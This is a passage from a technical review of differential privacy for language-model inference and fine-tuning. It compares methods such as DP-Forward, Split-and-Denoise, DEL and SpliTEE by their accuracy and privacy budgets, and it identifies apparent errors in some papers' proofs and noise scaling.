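| After layer 11 | 88.2 / 89.9 | 80.4 / 82.7 | 89.5 / 90.1 |
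| Final output | 88.7 / 90.6 | 81.0 / 82.7 | 89.9 / 90.4 |
| Gradients (DP-SGD) | 86.5 / 87.6 | 77.8 / 79.0 | 82.2 / 84.3 |
| No noise | 91.8 | 83.8 | 90.2 |

With noise on the input embeddings, the IMDb classifier is about as accurate as random guessing. The QQP classifier barely beats always answering "different", which would score about 63%. Raising the privacy budget from 1 to 8 hardly improves accuracy.

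Noise on the final output reduces accuracy so little partly because the output has fewer coordinates. The input has 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers with a total length of C, so a typical number is about C/314. The output has 768 numbers with the same total length, so a typical one is about C/28. The noise on each number is the same in both cases, so it is smaller relative to the output. The clean layers have also processed the text before the noise is added, so the noise affects only a small classifier. But the user's device must run all twelve layers, which leaves the server almost nothing to do. If the device only looks up embeddings, the first row of the table applies, and its accuracy on SST-2 is about 25 points below that of DP-SGD.

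DP-SGD has an advantage in this comparison because its test texts had no noise added, which left them unprotected from the server. When Du and colleagues added the same noise to them, accuracy on SST-2 at ε ≈ 8 fell by about ten points to 77.9%. But they also cite improved versions of DP-SGD that reached 92.5% on SST-2 and 85.7% on QQP at a central ε of 6.7. The SST-2 figure is higher than any DP-Forward result in the table, but it comes from RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, so they compare each method with its own noise-free baseline. By that measure, the DP-SGD variants lost 2.3 points on SST-2 and 6.2 on QQP, while DP-Forward with noise on the output lost less than 1.7 points on either task at ε ≈ 3.

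Training with DP-Forward took about as much time and graphics memory as ordinary training, while DP-SGD took over three times as much. DP-SGD has to clip a separate gradient for every example, and for BERT-Base each gradient has more than 110 million numbers, or about 440 megabytes. The gradients for a batch of 32 would take up 14 gigabytes. The noise DP-Forward adds to one text's embeddings takes up about 0.4 megabytes.

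The paper offers the token-level guarantee for devices that run only the embedding lookup. Each row then keeps its full length C instead of sharing it with 127 others, so the signal is about 11 times as strong for the same σ. Accuracy on IMDb rose from about 50% to about 70% at the same stated ε. But the guarantee is much weaker, because a budget of 8 per token amounts to about 260 for a text of 128 tokens, and the halved sensitivity in this variant weakens it further.

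### Accuracies above the ceiling

Du and colleagues also tested adding noise to the final output, with a text-level local guarantee and no shuffling. The SST-2 and IMDb test sets have about equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the ceiling Φ(μ/2) applies to both. The last column gives the ceiling for noise half as large as the guarantee requires.

| Stated text-level ε | SST-2 accuracy | IMDb accuracy | Ceiling | Ceiling with half the noise |
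|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.2% | 53.5% | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 1 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 77.4% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 95.2% |

Every reported accuracy is above the ceiling. Chance might explain the gaps in the first row, but not those in the other rows. The standard error is between 1 and 2 points for SST-2 and about 0.3 points for IMDb.

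All the results fit under the last column, so the experiments probably scaled the noise to C, even though the paper's proof for whole texts uses 2C. The paper gives the noise variance at ε = 8 as about 0.6, which matches the standard deviation of half-sized noise (0.60) rather than the correct variance for C = 1 (1.4). If this explanation is right, a stated ε of 8 is really about 19. The comparison with DP-SGD may have the same problem, and if so, DP-Forward's lead is smaller than it looks.

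### Larger models

Later tests on larger models mostly use metric differential privacy. Many replace each noised vector with the nearest embedding in a table, so the model receives a clean embedding, sometimes of the wrong word. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection (2025)* privately replaced words in this general way, and BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.5% to between 82.7% and 84.5%. Two earlier replacement methods gave 72% to 77%. The paper's explanation is that classification tolerates many replaced tokens.

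*SAP* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on classification and question answering with the same noise. The user's device added noise to the input embeddings and replaced each one with the nearest row of the embedding matrix. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks, which are classification, and a question-answering score for SQuAD, where the model writes answers to questions about a passage. The average length of the noise vector is 4,096 divided by the metric budget.

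| Metric budget | Average noise length | Financial news sentiment | SST | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2 | 92.2 | 81.5 | 10.6 |
| 700 | 5.9 | 96.5 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| 800 | 5.1 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 67.8 |
| No noise | 0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 82.7 |

At a privacy budget of 700, sentiment accuracy on SST is four points below normal, while the question-answering score drops by more than a third. Shen and colleagues point out that slight changes in the meaning of a few tokens can change a generated answer a lot.

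The mild losses in classification accuracy occur at noise levels that leave much of the text readable. With RoBERTa-Large and a metric budget of 50, accuracy on the financial task fell by about six points, and an attacker still recovered 61% of the tokens.

The clearest figures for noised vectors fed directly into a large model come from Gu and colleagues, whose quantiser closely imitates Gaussian noise. They sent all 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3 8B's embeddings with μ between 20 and 60 per token, which corresponds to an ε of about 280 to 2,060. Even after training a soft prompt to compensate, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 426 at μ = 20 and 262 at μ = 60, equivalent to choosing among hundreds of equally likely options for each token. The cosine between clean and noised vectors is at best 0.42 at μ = 60, so the model predicted the text poorly even when the vectors were fairly well preserved.

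*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of adding noise on four models. The first adds metric noise to the input embeddings, then replaces each noisy vector with a row of the embedding table. The second adds Gaussian noise to the vectors after the fifth layer, without clipping, so it has no ε. The table shows accuracy on Banking77, a test of sorting customers' messages to a bank into 77 types of request.

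| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no noise | Noise on embeddings | Noise after layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5% | 64.4% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 70.9% | 62.4% | 52.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66.5% | 77.9% | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 67.6% | 76.9% | 72.5% | 70.7% |

Noise after the fifth layer removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning and left the 8B Llama worse than before fine-tuning. It also gave little privacy. The strongest attack reconstructed the training messages with a word-overlap score of at least 0.97 out of 1 under this noise, compared with 0.82 to 0.96 under noise on the embeddings.

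On a set of counselling conversations, noise barely changed how much the two Llama models' replies overlapped with the reference answers. The overlap was 0.38 to 0.39 with noise and 0.39 without. But the untuned models already scored about 0.37, so the score had little room to fall, and the result doesn't show that the quality of generated text holds up under noise.

Jin and colleagues argue that the conflict between privacy and accuracy is built into next-token training. Since the labels are the text itself, a server that has the whole model can run the remaining layers on the vectors it receives and read off the predicted tokens. Fine-tuning tries to improve that same prediction, so noise strong enough to stop the server from reading the tokens also makes the training fail. They are promoting a rival method based on learned transformations, but they did test several noise levels for each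 model. Their argument is strongest when nothing on the user's side corrects for the noise.

Noise can also reduce accuracy more on longer texts. Harel, Gilboa and Pinter (2025), in *Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models*, replaced words in the test questions of four benchmarks and gave them to two models without retraining either. On SWAG, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short description, most of the methods performed about equally well, which they suggest is because the noise does less cumulative damage to shorter texts. Longer texts give a model more words over which to average out the noise, but a model that has never seen noised text has not learned to do this, and a longer question contains more words whose loss can spoil the answer. They also left common function words unchanged, along with the words missing from their embedding table (under 10%), so protecting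 every word would reduce accuracy further.

### Which budgets papers call acceptable

Published privacy budgets range from below 1 to several hundred, mostly because they protect different things. The last column converts the local budgets to the case where all 100 tokens of a text change, assuming correctly scaled Gaussian noise and δ = 1e-5.

| Source | Budget | Unit protected | ε for a 100-token text |
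|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 US census | 11.14 | One person's record, with a trusted curator | Not comparable |
| Du and colleagues, shuffled | 1 to 8 | One training example, with an honest shuffler | Not comparable |
| Du and colleagues, local | 0.5 to 16 | A whole text | 0.5 to 16 |
| PeCL | 1 to 10 | One token | 14 to 284 |
| Du and colleagues, token level | 8 to 24 | One token | 210 to 950 |
| Gu and colleagues | 280 to 2,060 | One token | 21,000 to 183,000 |
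| Shen and colleagues | 40 to 800 | One token, multiplied by distance | Depends on the embeddings |
| Jin and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.3 | One token, multiplied by distance and dimension | Depends on the embeddings |

Du and colleagues defend their privacy budgets by citing a classification for whole texts, which calls an ε below 10 strong privacy and one from 10 to 20 moderate. They also point out that many earlier papers used larger values of ε for the weaker token-level guarantee. The classification is generous for Gaussian noise, since an observer can tell two texts apart 84% of the time at ε = 10 and 96% of the time at ε = 20. Dong and colleagues would call the latter basically non-private.

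The ε values in the last two rows of the table can't be compared directly because the two papers use different conventions. Jin and colleagues multiply their ε by the embedding dimension when they draw the noise, so their setting of 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B is a metric budget of 0.2 × 4,096, or about 820, in the convention that Shen and colleagues use. The two papers add about the same amount of noise to embeddings of the same size, although Jin and colleagues report 0.2 and Shen and colleagues report 800.

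Programs split text into tokens differently, so the same budget per token can give different budgets per sentence. To compare methods, Li and colleagues multiply each token budget by the average number of tokens in a sentence. For one of their example sentences, two programs count 12 tokens and a third, which splits text into whole words, counts 8. A budget of 10 per token therefore becomes 120 for the sentence with the first two programs and 80 with the third.

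## Ways to recover accuracy

At a token budget of ε = 10, the noise on a 4,096-number embedding is about 64 times as long as the embedding. Researchers have tried to recover accuracy by cleaning the noised vectors, sending fewer numbers, training the model on noisy input and cancelling the noise inside trusted hardware. Cleaning the vectors on the server and training on public text leave the privacy guarantee unchanged, because both are post-processing. Other gains come from weakening the guarantee or trusting someone's hardware, so they aren't comparable with gains from post-processing.

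### Cleaning the vectors on the server

The noise scale is public, so the server can use it to estimate the clean vector. The simplest estimate shrinks the noised one. Balle and Wang show that if the clean coordinates are themselves normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation w, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is

ẽ · w² / (w² + σ²).

An embedding of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates has w = 1/64. At ε = 10, where σ = 1, the server therefore divides the noised vector by 4,097. This reduces the average squared error from 4,096 to just under 1, which is barely better than the error of 1 from replacing the vector with zeros. Shrinking also leaves the vector's direction unchanged, so its cosine with the clean embedding stays at about 0.016. The practical use of shrinking is to keep very long vectors from dominating the residual connections.

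Knowing the clipping bound doesn't help either. Balle and Wang cite a result that, when the only information about the clean vector is that its norm is at most C, the best possible estimator has a worst-case squared error of C²σ²/(σ² + C²/d), up to a constant factor. With the same numbers, this is again about 1.

The server also knows that the clean vector must be one of the clipped rows of the embedding table. The best estimate is then the average of all the rows, each weighted by its probability given the noised vector. This estimate is close to the clean vector only to the extent that the server can work out which token the user wrote. With the earlier table of 50,000 perpendicular rows and every token equally likely, the right row typically gets a weight of about 1 in 30,000 at ε = 10, so the estimate is almost the plain average of the table. At ε = 100, the right row usually gets most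 of the weight, but a nearest-neighbour search at that budget also identifies the token 84% of the time.

Mai and colleagues tried to express this conflict as a theorem. They prove that any server-side denoiser whose errors average to zero has an error of at least C/(e^(ηB) − 1), where C is a fixed amount set by how widely the clean vectors vary, η is the budget under metric differential privacy, and B is the greatest distance between two embeddings. At ηB = 1 the divisor is 1.7 and the bound is informative. At ηB = 50 the divisor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound permits an error of practically zero. The bound also doesn't cover shrinkage, whose errors don't average to zero.

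Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a transformer to restore the clean embeddings from the noised ones alone, then measured the AUC of the result on a paraphrase test. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and most of the scores were below 0.55.

### Correcting the output on the user's device

The user knows both the text and the noise, so Mai and colleagues moved the correction to the user's device. In Split-and-Denoise, the server runs the whole model on the noised and clipped embeddings and returns one vector that summarises the text. A small transformer on the device takes this vector, the noised embeddings and the noise, and predicts the vector the server would have returned for the clean text. The user gives the corrected vector to a classifier.

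The server's operator trains the small transformer in advance on about 100,000 public texts with simulated noise. Training took between 3 and 30 hours on one graphics card. The corrected vector stays on the device, so the correction causes no loss of privacy. The shortening step also raised the AUC of Google's T5 Large by between 7.5% and 15.5% on three tasks.

The table shows the AUC on the Quora question pairs with BERT-Base.

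| Metric budget η | Noised embeddings, no correction | Split-and-Denoise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | – | 0.650 |
| 50 | 0.511 | 0.674 |
| 100 | 0.535 | 0.675 |
| 500 | 0.557 | 0.691 |

Both columns use the same noise, so they have the same privacy guarantee. The improvement was smaller on other models. For example, GPT-2 Medium's AUC on the paraphrase test at η = 100 rose from 0.530 to 0.573.

In the first row, where η = 0.01, the average noise vector is 76,800 long and a BERT embedding has a length of roughly 1, so after shortening the device sends a nearly random direction. Mai and colleagues report a correlation below 0.005 between the clean and noised embeddings. The server's output can therefore contain almost no information about the text, yet the AUC is 0.650, against 0.691 with 50,000 times the budget. The small transformer probably achieves most of this performance by itself, since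 the noised embeddings and the noise together give it the clean text.

A later experiment by Gu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ran Split-and-Denoise at three noise levels, where a nearest-neighbour attack recovered 2%, 10% and 40% of tokens. The AUC on the question pairs was 0.673, 0.659 and 0.646 respectively. Weaker noise should have raised the AUC if the server's output mattered, but the AUC fell slightly. Neither group ran a control that replaced the server's output with a random vector to measure how much the score drops. If it hardly drops, the user could skip the server and have perfect privacy.

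This problem is hard to see from accuracy alone. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, BERT-Base scored 68.8% at η = 100, compared with 75.1% without noise. But about 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so always answering "yes" would be about as accurate.

The method also has trouble with larger models and text generation. On LLaMA and OPT-6.7B, Mai and colleagues got output vectors closer to the clean ones, but say accuracy still needed improvement. During generation, each token becomes input for the next, so errors accumulate. If the device used the clean text to correct a generated token before sending it to the server, it would also have to add noise again, using more of the privacy budget.

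The operator also has to retrain the correction model when the main model changes. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on 60,000 film reviews, the AUC on the paraphrase test fell to 0.575. Retraining the correction model on 1,000 examples brought it back to 0.631.

### Sending fewer numbers

A vector with fewer coordinates carries less noise in total at the same μ, and Gu and colleagues built their system, DEL, around this.

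An encoder on the device compresses each embedding 32-fold, from 4,096 numbers to 128 for Llama 3 8B. The device limits each of the 128 numbers to between −0.05 and 0.05 and rounds it at random. The server expands the result back to 4,096 numbers with a matching decoder, places a soft prompt of 100 learned vectors in front, and runs the model. The operator trains the encoder and decoder on public web text.

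With one bit per number, the rounding works like a biased coin. The device sends either +A or −A, and it sends +A with probability

(A + v) / 2A,

where v is the true value. On average the server receives v. For μ = 2, the value that corresponds to ε = 10, A has to be 0.568. A true value of 0.05 then becomes +A 54.4% of the time, and −0.05 does so 45.6% of the time. Each coin reveals very little, but 128 of them add up. The device sends 16 bytes per token instead of the 16,384 bytes that 4,096 ordinary numbers take.

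Gu and colleagues prove that the rounding is close to Gaussian noise with the same μ, but at this setting their theorem allows a gap of about 0.05 in both of an observer's error rates, which is far too loose to support δ = 1e-5. The guarantee still holds, because the exact probabilities for one-bit rounding can be added up. For two vectors at opposite corners of the allowed range, this gives a δ of about 6e-6 at ε = 10.

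Rounding adds the same error as Gaussian noise for vectors at the corners of the range and slightly more elsewhere. It saves bandwidth, but the gain in accuracy has to come from the compression and the prompt. The next table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for Llama 3 8B, with a soft prompt trained for each case. The cosines are for vectors that fill the allowed range.

| Numbers per token | Cosine, μ = 20 | Perplexity, μ = 20 | Cosine, μ = 60 | Perplexity, μ = 60 |
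|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.15 | 426 | 0.42 | 262 |
| 512 | 0.40 | 328 | 0.80 | 38 |
| 128 | 0.66 | 196 | 0.94 | 13 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 116 | 0.98 | 24 |

Compressing the embedding from 4,096 numbers to 128 cuts perplexity by a factor of 20 at μ = 60, with the same formal privacy guarantee. With only 32 numbers, the noise barely changes the compressed vector, but the compression removes too much information.

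The columns correspond to large privacy budgets, with token-level ε of about 280 and 2,060. At ε = 10, the cosine with 128 numbers per token is only 0.09. Raising it to 0.5 at that ε would require reducing each token to three numbers, which could hardly describe its meaning.

Gu and colleagues also compared DEL with plain clipping and Gaussian noise on newspaper text, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and training a soft prompt for each method. DEL had the lower perplexity. They matched the methods by the success rate of a nearest-row attack and describe this as the same privacy guarantee, but two methods with the same success rate can have different values of μ.

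A second comparison did hold μ equal, and DEL's vectors were closer to the clean ones than the Gaussian vectors were. But Gu and colleagues rounded the Gaussian vectors in a separate step to match the number of levels, which added further error.

### Training the model to expect noise

The soft prompt matters at least as much as the compression. On Llama 3 8B with 128 numbers per token, Gu and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 2,000 without the prompt and 13 with it at μ = 60. At μ = 40, they measured 4,280 without it and 32 with it. The operator trains only the prompt, about 410,000 numbers for Llama, and leaves the model's billions of parameters unchanged. A prompt trained at one noise level also works at others. The prompt trained at μ = 52 gave a perplexity of 36 at μ = 40, nearly as good as the one trained for that level.

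Some of this gain doesn't come from offsetting the noise. Gu and colleagues trained most of their prompts on text from the same collection as the test, so the prompt also adapts the model to that kind of text. They measured how closely generated passages matched the real continuation in meaning (higher is better). On Wikipedia text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.774 without any noise or prompt, while DEL scored 0.800 at a noise level where the attack recovered 20% of tokens. Noise can't make a model better, so the prompt must have done more than offset it. With a prompt trained on general web text, the score was 0.768, which is probably the fairer figure for an operator who has no sample of users' texts.

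At a stronger noise level, where the attack recovered 2% of tokens, the same two scores were 0.690 and 0.602. OPT-1.3B, a much smaller model that could run on the user's device, scored 0.695 by itself. Llama 2 7B, which was compressed to run locally in some of the tests, scored 0.772 uncompressed. For this task, a user who wanted strong privacy would have done better running a model locally than using the server.

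Du and colleagues changed the model itself, which takes more compute, using the noisy masked-word training on Wikipedia text described earlier. This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points, a small gain compared with the drop of about 30 points that noise on the input embeddings caused on SST-2.

### Replacing noised vectors with real tokens

To avoid giving the model noisy vectors, many systems replace each one with the nearest row of the embedding table. This is also post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. In the table of perpendicular rows, however, the nearest row is correct for only about one token in 1,100 at ε = 10.

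*Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism* reports results that look far better. The method clips a 300-dimensional word embedding, adds noise, and picks the nearest word in a vocabulary of 10,000. Each coordinate's noise follows a Laplace distribution cut off at ±A, which rules out extreme values. The paper counts a high share of unchanged words as a success. On Yelp reviews at ε = 0.05, the method left 70.5% of words unchanged, compared with 14.4% for Gaussian noise, 5.2% for ordinary Laplace noise, and 70.6% without noise.

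These results can't be right under the stated guarantee. At ε = 0.05 and a negligible δ, the program's output must have almost the same distribution whatever the input word is, so the share of words it leaves unchanged can't be much higher than the most common word's share of the text, which is usually around 5%.

The error is in the proof. For the settings in the paper and a small ε, the cutoff A is about 4C and the noise is almost uniform between −4C and 4C. Suppose one word's embedding is C on the first coordinate and zero elsewhere, and another's is −C there and zero elsewhere. The first coordinate of the noised vector then lies between −3C and 5C for the first word, and between −5C and 3C for the second. A value above 3C can only come from the first word, and such values occur about a quarter of the time for that word, so δ must be at least about 1/4, not the stated 4⁻³⁰⁰.

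The proof bounds the probability that the output is outside the other word's range in all 300 coordinates, but being outside it in one coordinate is enough to reveal the word. If two opposite embeddings of length C differ equally in every coordinate, at least one coordinate reveals the word 98.7% of the time. Choosing the nearest word afterwards hides some of this leakage, but the theorem no longer limits how much remains. Moving the cutoff far enough out to make out-of-range values rare in every coordinate would make the noise close to ordinary Laplace noise again.

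The flawed proof doesn't fully explain the high scores, because the Gaussian baseline also left 69% of words unchanged at ε = 0.5. With the paper's formula and δ, that noise has a standard deviation of about 115C per coordinate, which should make the nearest word practically random. The paper describes embeddings as a starting point for a model and trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, for 100 passes over the text. If the autoencoder relearned the words from the clean text, that would explain the high scores, but the post-processing rule would not apply.

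### Cancelling the noise in trusted hardware

In the methods above the model computes on noisy input. *SpliTEE* avoids this by removing the noise again. The trusted part of the provider's machine adds noise η to the input x of a large matrix multiplication and hands the sum to the untrusted graphics processor. The processor computes W(x + η) for a weight matrix W, and the trusted part subtracts Wη, which it worked out beforehand:

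W(x + η) − Wη = Wx.

With exact arithmetic, the noise cancels and the model's answers don't change. Nonlinear steps, such as computing the attention weights, stay in the trusted part because the noise would not cancel in them.

Subtracting the noise does not restore the input exactly, though, because computers round. A standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits. If x is 0.1234567 and the noise is 1,000, the computer stores the sum as roughly 1,000.12347, and subtracting 1,000 gives 0.1234741. The lost digits can't be recovered, and larger noise loses more of them. The noise here is large. If all the learned weights in a normalisation layer were 1, the sensitivity bound for Llama 3.2 3B would be about 825, and so would σ at μ = 1. The tighter bound mentioned in the discussion of clipping would reduce both the noise and the rounding errors.

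For 100 prompts, the table compares the model's 200-token answers with noise to its answers without noise. The paper calls its privacy parameter ε, but it is μ.

| μ for each noised vector | Average rounding error | Answers identical to the original | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0015 | 10% | 95.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.00023 | 67% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0.00011 | 84% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 98% | 99.96% |
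| 10 | 0.00001 | 100% | 100% |

A different answer isn't necessarily worse, because a tiny error can swap two nearly tied candidates for the next token and so change the rest of the answer. Artificially inflating the errors reduced similarity to 83% at an error of 0.01 and to 10% at 0.02. One multiplication in each layer needed so much noise that the errors ruined the output, so the trusted part does that multiplication itself. The whole system takes about half as long as running everything in the trusted part, and about eight times as long as an unprotected graphics processor.

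This method preserves accuracy better than any other here, but its guarantee covers much less than the table suggests. The graphics processor receives at least three noised vectors per token in each of the model's 28 layers. A 100-token prompt and a 200-token answer therefore produce about 25,000 vectors, nearly all of which can change if the first token of the prompt changes. With μ = 1 for each vector, the root-of-squares rule gives a combined μ of about 160 and an ε of about 13,000. *SpliTEE* acknowledges that a full count would include these repeats, but says that accounting for them would require overwhelming noise, and relies instead on the failure of the attacks it tested.

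Those attacks were weak. They used a language model trained to reconstruct the prompt from the inputs to the first layer. Each input is a normalised row of the embedding table, so without noise an observer could identify nearly every token by lookup, but the trained model scored only about 70% on a measure that combines the tokens it found and the ones it got wrong. At μ = 1,000 it recovered nothing meaningful. With equal layer weights at that μ, perpendicular embeddings would be about 78 apart and σ would be 0.8, so lookup would still find nearly every token. At μ = 1, lookup on a single vector would fail, but nobody tested an attack that combines the vectors from all the layers.

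Slalom, an older system with this design, hides the input perfectly by converting the numbers to integers and masking them with completely random ones. The conversion reduces accuracy. In the same test, none of the 100 answers matched the original, and similarity was 93%. *SpliTEE* is more accurate because it uses noise with a finite ε, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee. Both require the user to trust the hardware's manufacturer, unlike the other methods in this section.

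### Metric differential privacy

Metric differential privacy, the weaker guarantee that Split-and-Denoise uses, sets a separate limit for each pair of inputs. A mechanism M satisfies it with budget η if, for any inputs x and x′ and any output y,

P(M(x) = y) / P(M(x′) = y) ≤ e^(η · d(x, x′)),

where d is a distance, usually the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings.

Mai and colleagues meet the definition by drawing a noise vector with a random direction and a random length that averages 768/η for BERT-Base. The noise has a standard deviation of about √768/η, or 27.7/η, in any single direction. Suppose "lupus" is 0.5 from "arthritis" and 1.4 from "bicycle". For each pair, the next table shows the largest factor by which an output may favour one word over the other, and how often the best possible observer would choose correctly between the two words if they were equally likely.

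| η | Largest factor, near pair | Largest factor, far pair | Correct guesses, near pair | Correct guesses, far pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 148 | 1.2 million | 54% | 60% |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10⁶⁰ | 82% | 99% |

At η = 100, a server would often mistake "lupus" for "arthritis" but almost never for "bicycle". The formal factors are enormous because they cover the rare case in which the noise falls exactly along the line between the two words. These factors give users no useful assurance at the budgets where models still work.

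Values of η can't be compared directly with values of ε, or between models, because η depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every number in an embedding table were multiplied by ten, η would have to be divided by ten to keep the same protection. The number of coordinates also matters, since the noise in any one direction grows with the square root of that number. Mai and colleagues estimated that an observer learns almost nothing from the noised vectors up to η = 50 for BERT, 10 for GPT-2 and 0.1 for T5, whose embeddings lie much further apart.

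If the embeddings have a known maximum distance D, η can be roughly converted to an ordinary ε. Metric noise in hundreds of dimensions behaves almost like Gaussian noise with μ ≈ ηD/√d, where d is now the number of coordinates. With η = 100, D = 1.4 and d = 768, μ is about 5, which corresponds to an ε of about 34 at δ = 1e-5. Few papers report this ε. Comparing methods at the same attack success rate, as Gu and colleagues do, at least avoids comparing η with ε directly.

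Changing the definition of privacy does not make a method more accurate, because noise of a given length harms the model equally under any definition. If embeddings are up to 2 apart and η = 10 is reported as a budget of 10, the noise is half as long as an ordinary budget of 10 would require. The model is more accurate, but the privacy factor for the most distant pair is e²⁰ rather than e¹⁰.
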